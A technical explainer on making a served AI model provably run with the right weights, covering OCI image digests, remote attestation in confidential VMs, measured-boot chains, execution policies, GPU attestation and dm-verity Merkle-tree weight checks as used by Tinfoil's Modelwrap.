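# Attesting container images by hash so that a served model runs only with the right weights

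## Container images, hashes and remote attestation

A company that has trained an AI model may want to run it on another firm's computers. In May 2026, for example, Google was offering Gemini 3.0 in preview on Dell servers on customers' own premises, and the developer SpaceXAI planned to bring its models to the same kind of machine, according to NVIDIA, whose processors those servers use. Whoever runs such a machine could in principle copy the model, read what people type into it, or replace it with a cheaper one. Someone who uses the service over a network sees only the text it returns, and may well want to know which model wrote it.

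Engineers can combine image hashes with remote attestation to help ensure that a served model runs only with the right weights. They package the program that runs the model as a container image, which is identified exactly by a short value called a hash. They then start it on a processor that signs a statement of which program it started. The program hashes the model's files and stops if the result differs from a fixed value. A remote user can check the processor's signature instead of relying on the operator's word.

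### Weights, the server program and the container image

A trained model is mostly its weights, the numbers that training produced. The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. Many models in daily use are smaller. *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports on a 64-gibibyte model with 35 billion weights.

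The inference server is the program that loads the weights, takes requests and returns the model's output. It has to multiply the user's input by the weights, so it needs both unencrypted. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So even if a company encrypts its model well on disk, the decrypted weights are somewhere in the machine for as long as the model is answering.

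Operators usually install a server of this kind as a container image, a read-only bundle of a program and everything it needs to run. Chainguard's *What is the Open Container Initiative?* lists the main parts: a set of file-system layers, a configuration, and a manifest that ties them together. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) specifies the common format, which identifies each part by a digest. A digest is the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With SHA-256, the usual function, the digest of content C is the text "sha256:" followed by SHA-256(C) in 64 hexadecimal characters. Anyone with the content can recompute its digest, and there is no known way to find two different contents with the same one.

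The manifest contains the digests of the layers and the configuration. If one byte of a layer changes, that layer's digest changes, which changes the manifest and therefore the manifest's own digest. This 71-character digest thus fixes the contents of the entire image. A user can fetch the image from a source they don't trust and check it by hashing it again. As OCI states, this works only if the digest itself reaches the user by a secure route, because an attacker who can replace both the image and the digest can make them match.

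### Why the weights usually stay outside the image

A single digest would cover both program and model if the weights were a layer of the container image, but most operators keep the weights separate, and size is the obvious reason. AWS warns that large images delay the start of a service, which is a problem when an operator adds servers to handle a surge in requests. KAITO's *Model as OCI Artifacts*, the documentation of a tool for running models on clusters of machines, reports that taking the weights out of the base image cut the build time for a large model such as Falcon-40B from nearly two hours to minutes, because a software update no longer required repacking the model.

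Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a different reason for keeping weights out of the image, one that doesn't depend on storage or bandwidth costs. All parties need to be able to inspect the image, so its contents are normally not secret, and anything confidential in it could be reverse engineered. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the image hold only a generic loader, which receives encrypted weights from outside. The same loader can serve many models and needs few changes, so a reviewer who has studied it once can keep relying on that review.

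Keeping the weights outside the image also has drawbacks. AWS's *Decoupling model artifacts* points out that the operator must now handle downloads, retries, storage and cleanup, which the image registry used to handle. Microsoft engineers have tested images that carry the weights as layers, with signatures and records of origin, and they list both among the properties a company loses by keeping the weights elsewhere. More important here, the image's digest no longer identifies the model the server will load, so two operators can run byte-identical images with different models. The weights therefore have to be tied back to the image some other way, and the usual candidate is a second hash, computed from the weights, which the server verifies before it will run the model, a check called the weight gate.

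### Trusted execution environments and confidential VMs

Encryption has protected stored files and network traffic for years. But Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it. On an ordinary computer, the operating system and anyone with administrator rights can read all of that memory. On a rented computer, the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read it too.

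A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields a running program from the machine's administrators. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine in the hardware encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when a computation requires it. An administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. The TEE also switches off the debugging tools that would let someone outside pause the program or watch it run.

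Some TEEs protect a single process, but the kind that matters most for AI is the confidential VM, which protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* claims that even administrators with full system privileges cannot reach the data or models inside one. Containers can run in confidential VMs with little rewriting. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (2026) describes an open-source system, Confidential Containers, that runs each group of containers in its own small confidential VM. Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those chips too, and some recent ones have a protected mode for this.

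### Measurement, attestation report, nonce and verifier

Isolation alone doesn't show a remote party what is running inside a TEE. An operator could run spyware in one that works perfectly. The hardware therefore records a measurement, which is a hash of the software and configuration present when the protected environment starts. On request, it issues an attestation report containing the measurement, signed with a key held in the hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on sealing the gateways that pass requests to AI providers, adds that the software inside can put some bytes of its choice into the report before the hardware signs it.

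Whoever checks the report is the verifier, and a typical exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, the nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The software in the TEE passes the nonce to the hardware and gets back a signed report that contains it.
3. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
4. It compares the measurement with the values it is prepared to accept, and the nonce with the one it sent.

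Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report, alter the machine, and send the old report to everyone who asked. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. But *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the standard vocabulary for the field, cautions that a device may have collected the values in a report long before signing them. A measurement from start-up can be weeks old when the hardware signs it. It identifies the program that started but does not show whether somebody has since broken into that program.

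The same document distinguishes the verifier from the relying party, the one who acts on the verdict, though a single program often plays both roles. Among its example uses is a manufacturer that hands over a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only to a device that has passed attestation. (In AI governance, as RAND's guide shows, "attestation" can also mean assurances about a model's performance or fairness. The hardware's signature carries no such assurance.)

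The main limit of attestation is that it "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it. A measurement is only a number until someone has matched it to source code that they, or someone they trust, have read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that if the model's owner builds the image alone, the other parties cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks users' data, and if the operator builds it, the owner cannot rule out one that leaks the weights. They prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the published source itself and confirms that it gets the same result.

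### The weight owner, the machine operator and the client

This arrangement involves three parties, though one organization may fill two of the roles. For example, a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both operator and client.

Weight owners fear theft because weights are expensive to train and a stolen copy cannot be recalled. This worry has prompted work such as a proposed open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips.

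The machine operator has to run a sealed program that it cannot look into. NVIDIA's account of confidential AI factories includes the operator's concern that the tenant's program might carry malicious code or try to break out into the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead stress a commercial motive. The operator wants to be able to assure the other two parties that it cannot see their secrets, so that they will be willing to use its machines. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves the operator trusted for availability, because no TEE can stop it from cutting the power or refusing to launch the virtual machine.

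The client worries about what happens to its prompts. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that users have no evidence that the software handling their requests does not retain their data. He points to signs of privacy failures that the security company Dragos reported at several providers in November 2026, some of them on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers, afterwards withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention offering. The client also worries about substitution. Xie and colleagues observe that a gateway's user cannot tell from outside whether a response is the provider's own or a replacement, and the same is true of any server the user cannot inspect.

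The ordinary ways of serving a model protect only one side. NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for deploying proprietary models contrasts a cloud service run by the model's maker, which protects the weights but requires the client to hand over its data, with openly released weights on the client's own machines, which protect the data but require the maker to give up the model. Confidential computing is supposed to protect both. Hashes suit that aim well because the client can recognise a set of weights by their hash without seeing them. The client learns that these are the same weights that the owner published a hash for, or that an auditor tested, but not whether the model is any good.

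### Why a hash check at start-up proves nothing to anyone else

This hardware is necessary because a software check alone gives others no assurance when the operator controls the machine on which it runs. Suppose the weight owner puts a short script in the image that hashes the weight file, compares the result with the expected value and exits if the two differ. The script helps the operator catch a corrupted download or the wrong file. But the operator can delete the comparison, replace the expected hash with that of a different model, or let the check pass on the right file and swap the file before the server loads it. The operator can also skip the script, run any model, and send the client the line "weights verified" that the script would have printed.

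Publishing the image's digest does not fix this, because the digest identifies the correct image but does not show the client whether that image is running. Having the script sign its result with a key stored in the image does not help either, since the operator can read the image and take the key.

The problem in every case is that the software reports on its own integrity. Birkholz and colleagues instead require that the layer being examined have no way to falsify the evidence about itself. Normally, an earlier layer measures the next one before starting it, in a chain that begins with hardware the manufacturer vouches for. A client who accepts a report therefore trusts the chip maker instead of the operator, which is an improvement only to the extent that the chip resists tampering by an operator with physical access to it.

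Now suppose the same script is inside an image that the hardware measures. The operator can still edit the script, but the edited image has a different measurement, which appears in the report, so the verifier rejects it. The hardware identifies the code that checks the weights but does not check the weights itself. The client infers that a server running this code could not have started answering requests unless the weights matched. That inference is only as reliable as the code, because attestation identifies the code without checking it for flaws. The inference fails if the expected hash comes from a setting outside the measurement, which the operator can change freely, or if the file can still change between the check and the loading.

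Anyone who means to rely on such a system faces three questions. Can its designers make the server refuse the wrong weights even though the operator controls the disk that supplies them? Can a client verify that a particular response came from the attested image, rather than only that such an image is running somewhere? Can anyone extract the weights from a running instance, where they must be decrypted for the model to work? On the last question, NVIDIA's own threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) and flaws in the server program from what confidential computing protects against.

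## How a hardware signature comes to cover a container image

The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine it starts, including the firmware and operating system. Software in the running machine usually launches the container that holds the inference server later, after the launch measurement is final. Without some further link, a genuine attestation report identifies the operating system but not the program answering requests.

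In SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs, the hypervisor loads the initial contents into the VM's memory page by page, and a security processor on the chip adds each page to a running hash. When the launch ends, that hash becomes the launch measurement. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft design for confidential containers, describes two other fields in the signed report. The hypervisor fills the host data field with 256 bits at launch and cannot change it afterwards. Software inside the VM fills the report data field with up to 512 bits whenever it requests a report.

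Johnson and colleagues also describe the attack this gap allows. The host starts exactly the containers the verifier expects and waits until they have received a secret, such as a decryption key. It then loads further containers that open the group to remote control. A more recent report would not help, because the verifier has already acted on the earlier one.

### Packing the container into the launch image

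One remedy is to include the whole container in the image that is measured at launch. For AWS Nitro Enclaves, a build tool packs an ordinary container image and a Linux kernel into a single enclave image file. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists the registers that hold the measurements. PCR0 covers the image file, PCR1 the kernel and its boot files, and PCR2 the application. The build command prints all three as SHA-384 hashes, so the developer knows the expected values before anything runs. AWS's own hypervisor signs the measurements, so a client who relies on the signature is trusting the company that runs the machine.

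An enclave started in debug mode reports all-zero registers. The verifier has to reject those, and the client Xie and colleagues built for their sealed gateway does so.

Packing everything together fixes the bytes exactly, but the developer did not produce all of them. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits found that building an enclave involves a good deal of implicit trust. The firm advises developers to check the kernel's version and hash, review its boot command line, and verify the code of several pre-compiled programs, including the first one that runs inside the enclave. A developer who skips these checks still gets a correct hash, but it covers a binary they have never examined.

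### A chain of hashes from the boot command line

Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, keeps the container separate and makes the measured part commit to it. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* sets out the chain:

1. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's initial files and its command line, a short text of start-up options.
2. That text contains the SHA-256 hash of a configuration file.
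3. A program in the boot process hashes the configuration file on disk and compares the two values.
4. The configuration file lists the container images to run. It also holds a hash of the model's weights.
5. On a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), the boot process checks their attestation too.
6. The containers start.

As Tinfoil (2026) explained when it opened the system to customers' own programs, the configuration file identifies each image by its SHA-256 digest. Write H for the hash function, c for the configuration file, d for the image digest and m for the measurement. Then, schematically:

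m = H(firmware, kernel, initial files, command line containing H(c)), where c contains d

If one byte of the container image changes, d changes, and so do c, H(c) and m. A client who checks only m has therefore also checked the image.

That conclusion holds only if the measured part includes the programs that compare c with the command line and the downloaded image with d, or if those programs are on a disk whose hash the measured part enforces. Otherwise the operator could delete a comparison without changing m.

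The chain would also break if the processor measured the firmware and the kernel but not the command line. The operator could write a configuration file that names their own container, put that file's hash on the command line, and boot. The file would match the hash, and the report would be identical to the one for the intended container.

The link to the image is probably the easiest to break by accident. Besides its digest, a container image can have a tag, which is a readable name such as "latest". Whoever controls the registry can point the tag at a different image at any time. If the configuration file names the image by tag, c and m stay the same even though the program the tag points to changes with every update.

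Trustee is the open-source software that verifies reports for Confidential Containers. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a developer who downloads release 0.21.0 gets a fixed configuration, but that configuration requests all three component images by the tag "latest". The developer therefore runs whichever versions are current that day. NVIDIA warns that these do not match the release and provides digests to use instead.

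### A measured policy for everything that starts later

Tinfoil's chain works well when one party decides in advance what a machine will run. Large operators instead use Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines and sends the commands to start and stop them. They want to keep using it with confidential VMs, but those commands come from the party the VM is meant to exclude. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) states that Confidential Containers treats the Kubernetes control plane as untrusted, so the VM must verify every specification it receives.

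Johnson and colleagues reject moving the control software into the VM because the cloud provider could then no longer manage the containers, and everyone else would have to trust the container's owner. A bank's customer, for example, would have to trust the bank to run only the expected commands. A client of an AI service would have to trust the weight owner in the same way.

Parma lets the host issue commands but restricts which ones the VM carries out. The customer writes an execution policy and computes its hash. The host passes the policy into the VM and puts the hash into the host data field, and software inside the VM hashes the policy again to check that the two hashes match. If the host substitutes a laxer policy and reports its true hash, the verifier rejects the report. If the host reports the expected hash instead, the check inside the VM fails.

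From then on, the agent that starts containers inside the VM consults the policy before each of 17 kinds of action. For example:

- **Attaching an image layer.** The policy must list the layer's root hash, a single hash that commits to every block of a disk. The Linux feature dm-verity then checks each block as the VM reads it.
- **Combining layers.** The order must match the policy, since a later layer can replace files from an earlier one.
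- **Creating a container.** The command, environment variables, working directory and attached folders must be the permitted ones.
- **Running an extra process or dumping the program's stack.** The policy has to permit it.

Johnson and colleagues call the result an inductive proof. The hardware signs only the starting state. If every action the policy allows preserves confidentiality and integrity, then so does any sequence of those actions, and the signature in effect covers states that did not exist when the hardware produced it. The argument is sound in form, but the inductive step depends on the checks being designed correctly, which they assert but do not formally verify. It also depends on the end user reading the policy and finding it acceptable.

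In tests that included an inference server, the policy checks reduced speed by about 1% or less. Maintenance is a bigger burden, because a security patch changes the image, which changes the policy and its hash. Every key-release rule that names the old hash then needs an update.

Confidential Containers applies the same idea through Kata, the software that launches its VMs. The policy has a separate hash because the VM images are generic, while each workload needs its own policy, according to a 2025 talk on the project at the developer conference FOSDEM. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* documents one implementation, called Contrast. A tool on the customer's side reads the Kubernetes files, records each image's digest and generates the policy. The policy's hash reaches the signed report as part of a larger start-up document, through the host data field on AMD processors or its equivalent on Intel's.

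In Parma, the host downloads the image and the VM checks each layer, whereas in Confidential Containers the VM downloads the image itself. Contrast also has the VM download the image, and lets it proceed only if the digest matches. Red Hat points out that an image downloaded inside the VM occupies the VM's own memory, and that the default of 2 gigabytes is too small for larger images.

Edgeless Systems acknowledges that Contrast's policies don't stop the host from starting containers in any order, leaving some out, or dropping environment variables. It also notes that disks other than the container's root disk get no integrity check. If the weight check runs in its own container, the host can leave that container out, so the inference server must refuse to run without the check's result. A server that reads the expected hash from an environment variable must treat a missing variable as a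 failure.

A policy can also be correctly enforced and still allow too much. Red Hat's *Configure* warns customers not to use Kata's default policy in production, because it is permissive. At a minimum, they must disable the request that runs a new process inside a container. Otherwise a cluster administrator can open a command line inside the confidential VM and read the data there. The hardware, signature and image digest would all still be genuine, so only a verifier who knew what the policy allowed could detect the problem.

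### A measured launcher that reports the image

Google's Confidential Space lets the operator start any container and reports which one it was. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a minimal operating system that runs a single container. It records measurements in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. Software can extend the TPM's registers but cannot overwrite them:

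new value = H(old value, new measurement)

The final value depends on every measurement and their order, so a malicious program that runs late cannot erase the record of what ran before it. Microsoft notes that this procedure, called measured boot, gives more detail than a single launch measurement because a verifier can replay the event log step by step.

Hashes of the bootloader and kernel go into the registers first. The kernel's command line includes the system disk's root hash, which covers the launcher program stored on that disk. The launcher downloads the container and measures it and its settings before starting it. Google's attestation service checks the TPM's signature, replays the log and issues a signed token. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the token lists the image digest, the full command, any environment variables the operator has overridden, and whether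 debugging is on.

The operator controls the setting that tells the launcher which image to fetch. If the operator substitutes another image, that image's digest appears in the token. The token's recipient must then reject it, and a careless rule for accepting tokens defeats the earlier protections. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes a debug version of the operating system that gives the operator remote login with full administrator rights. A container has the same digest on the debug and production versions, so a rule that checks only the digest accepts a machine on which the operator can read everything.

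*Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, lists this mistake as a threat that no existing control mitigates. It recommends that customers' rules require the token to carry the attribute "STABLE", which Google gives only to supported production versions, normally for about six months. A careful rule should also check the command and the overridden variables, since the right program may behave quite differently with the wrong settings.

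Google supplies the hypervisor, the virtual TPM, the firmware and the attestation service, and its threat model excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself. The review by Pey and colleagues covered a newer arrangement on Intel processors, in which Intel's attestation service can verify the report. Their conclusion that this removes the need for implicit trust in Google seems too strong. By their own account, Intel's service downloads its reference values and policies from Google, which signs them, and a corrupted store of those values could let altered firmware pass verification.

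### Bringing the GPU into the chain

None of this protects the weights if the VM sends them to an unprotected GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways of extending the protected boundary. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own trusted execution environment. Engineers must attach the others to the processor's environment as an extension of it. With an H100-style chip, the VM usually decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, so both the processor and the GPU need attestation.

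Tinfoil's boot process runs NVIDIA's attestation tool on each GPU to confirm that it is in its protected mode. If the check fails, the boot stops and no container starts. The client checks only the processor's report, not the GPU's evidence. That report shows that the VM started with code that would have stopped the boot if a GPU had failed the check. Without the GPU check, an operator could pair a correctly measured VM with a GPU in normal mode and read the weights from the GPU's memory.

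Confidential Containers can instead send both kinds of evidence to a remote verifier, where NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's part. NVIDIA also requires every GPU on the host to be in protected mode, and a VM that uses several GPUs must take all of them. Google's token reports the GPU's mode as "ON", "OFF" or "DEVTOOLS", a developer mode that works like protected mode but with security turned off. A verifier should accept only "ON", but Google notes that even then the claim attests to the GPU's driver, not the whole device.

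### Where the expected value comes from

A verifier can only compare a measurement with a value it already has. Google's tutorial *Use Confidential Space with protected resources* gives an example in which a fictional maker of wearable devices wants to send health data to another firm's program. The maker reviews the program's code, notes the image digest, and writes its own verification logic. This works if the image was built from the code the maker reviewed. Reviewing the code does not establish that, because somebody else may have compiled the image from different code.

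A reproducible build fills that gap. Tinfoil builds its VM image this way, from fixed versions of every component. It keeps each configuration file in a public repository. Each new release there triggers an automated workflow that builds the image, computes the expected measurements, and signs them. The workflow then records the signed measurements in Sigstore, a public log whose existing entries can't be changed. Before sending any data, Tinfoil's client software fetches the server's report and the signed log entry and compares their measurements.

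A log of this kind makes it difficult to release a bad server secretly, though it can't prevent a bad release. An operator who wants to give one customer a doctored server must either publish its measurement publicly or have the client reject the connection. The client should require proof that the entry is in the log and that the current log extends the one it last saw. Otherwise, whoever runs the log could show different customers different histories.

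Following the log automatically can let in a harmful release. Tinfoil sends requests through a router that runs in its own confidential VM. The router admits a model server if the server's measurement matches the latest release in the assigned repository. If Tinfoil published a harmful release, the router would accept it until somebody read the source and objected. The client is therefore trusting whatever Tinfoil publishes in that repository, along with the people who watch it.

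Xie and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. The client audits the source, rebuilds it, checks the result against the operator's signed and logged manifest, and then accepts only that one measurement. They prove that the client's data reaches only a server running the audited build, except with a probability of at most:

P(forged hardware report) + P(hash collision) + P(forged operator signature)

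With sound hardware and standard cryptography, each term is negligible. The proof assumes a deterministic build. It does not establish that the audited source is honest, which Xie and colleagues say a review can make more likely but cannot guarantee.

Their gateway is unusually easy to audit because its trusted path has only 851 lines of code. In a small trial, they planted ten violations in the code; one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. It is unclear whether an inference server could be audited as easily, because it needs GPU drivers and a much larger operating system. Tinfoil uses a trimmed version of Ubuntu Linux because GPU workloads need its broad driver support.

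When images change often, it is easier for a verifier to accept a signature than a digest. Google explains that a rule based on digests needs an update for every new image, whereas a rule can name a public key once and accept any image signed with the matching private key. AWS's PCR8 register similarly identifies the certificate used to sign the enclave image. But unless another rule excludes them, the verifier accepts every image the key's holder ever signs, including old ones with known flaws. If the image contains the expected weight hash, the signer can also change which model the server accepts by signing a new image, without any verifier's approval. The digest is therefore the better choice for a client who wants to know exactly which model is running.

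### Identifying code is not vouching for it

A matching hash does not show that the code is safe. If an inference server has a bug that lets a crafted request read its memory, the attestation report will still be valid. Google's threat model excludes supply-chain attacks on the firmware, the kernel, the container software and the program's third-party components, and assumes that data owners have had the container image audited. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises users to harden their programs against attacks from the host, and to consider the whole software and hardware supply chain when data is highly sensitive.

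In the NCC Group review, Pey and colleagues found no major vulnerabilities in Confidential Space, but its kernel lacked several standard defences, which they rated as a low-severity problem. A machine with that kernel would correctly have passed attestation, because it was running exactly the software that Google had published.

For models whose theft would be especially dangerous, RAND recommends more than a known hash, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The code must also be specified in advance, signed, and audited to establish that it does not leak the weights.

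## How a server is made to refuse weights with the wrong hash

The processor finishes its launch measurement before the inference server reads any weights. The server then loads the weights, which can total hundreds of gigabytes, from a disk that the operator controls, and the signed measurement does not cover them directly. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the documentation of a network that runs AI models in confidential VMs, treats models as too large to include in the hardware's measurements.

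The AI service Venice offers a tier that encrypts prompts to an attested machine. Bednar audited that tier in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* and found that the attestation doesn't cover the serving software or the model weights. Customers therefore get evidence of where a prompt went, but not of which model answered it.

*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes a server that attests at launch to the hash its weights should have and to the code that will check them against it. The attestation report can therefore be evidence of which weights the server runs, even though it is signed before they arrive.

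### The argument and its premises

Write r for the expected hash. The argument has four premises:

1. The measurement covers both r and the code that enforces it.
2. That code never gives the server data that fails to match r.
3. The server answers only with weights it received through that code.
4. r is the hash of the model the client expects.

If all four premises hold and the hardware's signature is genuine, every answer comes from the expected model. The signature helps establish only the first premise. Someone has to establish the other three by reading code and recomputing hashes.

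Tinfoil includes r in the measurement through its configuration file, whose hash is on the measured command line. COCOON appears to leave the model's hash out of the measurement. Its documentation lists that hash among the runtime variables, and COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* excludes runtime variables from the measurement on the grounds that they cannot affect security or correctness. Together, the two pages imply that an operator can start a genuine COCOON image with any model. The measured code enforces whichever hash it received and advertises that hash to clients along with the model's name.

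This can still work, but it leaves more to the client, who must compare the advertised hash with a list of acceptable ones and trust the measured code to advertise the hash it enforces. COCOON publishes a registry of supported model hashes for this purpose, and its own team currently manages it. A client who skips the comparison has no protection against being served a cheaper model.

The code that enforces the hash check also has to match its published source, and Tinfoil's public log does not prove this on its own. Until an auditor has rebuilt the VM image from that source, the measurement identifies the code but does not show that it checks the weights.

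### Why checking the disk once is not enough

The simplest gate is a program that hashes the weight file, compares the result with r, and starts the inference server if they match. On a disk the operator controls, the operator can defeat it without breaking into the VM:

1. The checking program reads the file from beginning to end, and the host supplies the genuine bytes.
2. The hash equals r, so the program starts the inference server.
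3. The server opens the same file and reads it again in order to load the model.
4. This time the host supplies different bytes.

The attack works because the VM's disk is virtual. Software on the host handles each read and can return different data for the same block at different times. Linux keeps recently read data in memory, so the server might get the copy that the program checked. But a large model may not fit in that cache, and the kernel can discard cached data whenever it needs the space. Some inference programs map the weight file into memory rather than copying it, so they may read parts of it from the disk again long after start-up.

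A digital signature on the model files has the same weakness if the software verifies it only once. Tinfoil considered Sigstore's tool for signing models but rejected it because a malicious hypervisor could alter the disk after the check.

One way to stop the host from swapping the weights between the check and their use is to copy the file into protected memory before hashing it. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave receives the encrypted model, decrypts it in its own memory, hashes that copy, and shuts down if the hash is wrong. The host cannot change that copy, but it can change the file on disk, so the server must not read the weights from disk again after the check.

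This approach needs enough protected memory for the whole file. Schnabl and colleagues tested it with a model of 8 billion weights compressed to 4 bits each, which takes only a few gigabytes. For a model of several hundred gigabytes, the VM would need that much main memory before anything reached the GPUs. A server could instead hash the data as it streams to the GPUs and refuse to answer until the final comparison succeeds. The loader would then process unverified data, so a malicious file could exploit a bug in the loader before the check finished.

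### Checking every block on every read

The other design checks each block of the weight disk whenever the server reads it, using dm-verity, the same Linux feature that Parma uses for image layers. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers* (2024) recommends it for the operating-system disk of a confidential VM, which neither the host nor the storage provider should be able to alter. Tinfoil applied it to models after noticing that weights, like an operating-system disk, are large and read-only, and that any change to them matters.

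dm-verity uses a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that ends in a single value. As Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* explains, the tool that prepares the disk divides it into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and computes a hash of each:

h = SHA-256(salt, block)

The tool puts the salt, a fixed value, in front of every block before hashing it. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit into one 4,096-byte block. The tool packs the hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks in the same way, and repeats until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash, which serves as r.

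For a 140 GB model, the tree has four levels of hash blocks:

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Hashes of the level above | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Hashes of the level above | 17 | 70 KB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KB |

The hash blocks add up to about 1.1 GB. For any large model, the extra storage is close to 1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 of the model's size, or about 0.8%.

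When the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the tree. It then hashes the hash block that contains the entry, compares that with the next level, and continues until it reaches r. This takes five hashes for the 140 GB model, but most reads need only one because the kernel keeps verified hash blocks in the VM's protected memory.

The host stores the tree as well as the data, but the tree needs no protection of its own. If the host changes a data block, the block's hash no longer matches its entry in the tree, so the host must change that entry too. This alters the hash block containing the entry, so the host must also change the entry one level up, and so on to the top. There the kernel compares the result with r, which the host cannot change without changing the measurement. To avoid detection, the host would have to find two different blocks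 with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to do that.

Linux also has fs-verity, a version for individual files. Reads of corrupted data fail there too, including reads through a memory-mapped file, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*. But a model normally consists of many files, including weights, settings and a vocabulary. With dm-verity, one root hash covers the entire filesystem, including the files' names and arrangement.

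The setup options matter as much as the hash. With the option "ignore_corruption", the kernel logs a bad block but still returns it to the server. With "check_at_most_once", it verifies each data block only on the first read. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this detects only changes made while the disk was offline. A host could then supply the right block first and a different one later, as in the attack on the one-time check. A reviewer who finds r in the measured configuration therefore also has to check which options the measured code uses to start dm-verity.

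### How Modelwrap packages a model

Tinfoil's tool for this is called Modelwrap. It is open source and starts from a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The user names the model and a commit, which identifies one fixed version of its files. Modelwrap then works as follows:

1. It downloads that version, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums, and puts them in a standard directory layout.
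2. It writes them into an image in EROFS, a Linux filesystem format for read-only data.
3. It runs a standard utility, veritysetup, to build the Merkle tree and compute r.
4. It stores the filesystem and the tree together in a single file.

Other people can check r only if they can reproduce the image exactly, and filesystem images tend to pick up accidental differences, since a newer version of the packaging software may arrange the same files differently. Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that each package follows a numbered specification that fixes the layout and the tools. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the tool's technical documentation, adds that the packing program runs inside a container image identified by digest. The salt, which veritysetup would otherwise choose at random, is the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and version. The same version of a model, packed under the same specification,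 therefore always gives the same r.

The customer copies the result into the configuration file. The entry contains the Hugging Face commit, r, and the position on the disk where the data ends and the area for the hash tree begins. In Tinfoil's example, which uses the model Gemma 4 31B, the data ends after about 62.6 billion bytes, about the size of 31 billion weights at two bytes each. When Tinfoil published its account in February 2026, r was still on the kernel's command line rather than in the configuration file. In either place, a different r produces a different measurement.

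At boot, software in the VM checks the configuration file, opens the weight disk through dm-verity using r, and mounts it read-only. The hash area of a dm-verity disk usually starts with a header that lists settings such as the salt and block size. The host could alter that header, so Tinfoil's July 2026 release ignores it. It hard-codes the block size, recomputes the salt from the attested name and version, and takes the data size from the attested position.

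The inference server then reads its files as usual while the kernel checks them. Tinfoil uses vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, without modification, so reviewers don't have to study a private version.

Tinfoil measured the costs on three models between 549 MB and 554 GB:

- **Packing.** The smallest model took 5 seconds. GPT-OSS-120B, at 183 GB, took about 4 minutes, and Kimi K2, at 554 GB, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. The operator packs each version once.
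- **Storage.** The hash tree added about 0.8%, as the arithmetic above predicts.
- **Loading.** Reading all the files from a fast NVMe drive, with nothing cached, took about 80% longer than without verification.
- **Answering requests.** There was no slowdown once the weights were in GPU memory, because the server no longer reads them from the disk.

At that rate, a load that would have taken one minute takes one minute and 48 seconds. The delay matters mainly to an operator who has to start extra servers during a surge. The slowdown should be smaller on a slow disk, where the server spends most of its time waiting for data anyway.

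Newer kernels should also reduce the loading time that verification adds. Tinfoil plans to use improvements in Linux 6.19 that speed up uncached dm-verity reads by roughly 35%. That figure comes from Biggers (2025), whose patch lets dm-verity hash two blocks at a time, though Biggers warned that the measurement "jumps around a lot". If Tinfoil's machines got the full speedup, loading with verification would take about 33% longer than without it (1.8/1.35 ≈ 1.33), instead of 80% longer.

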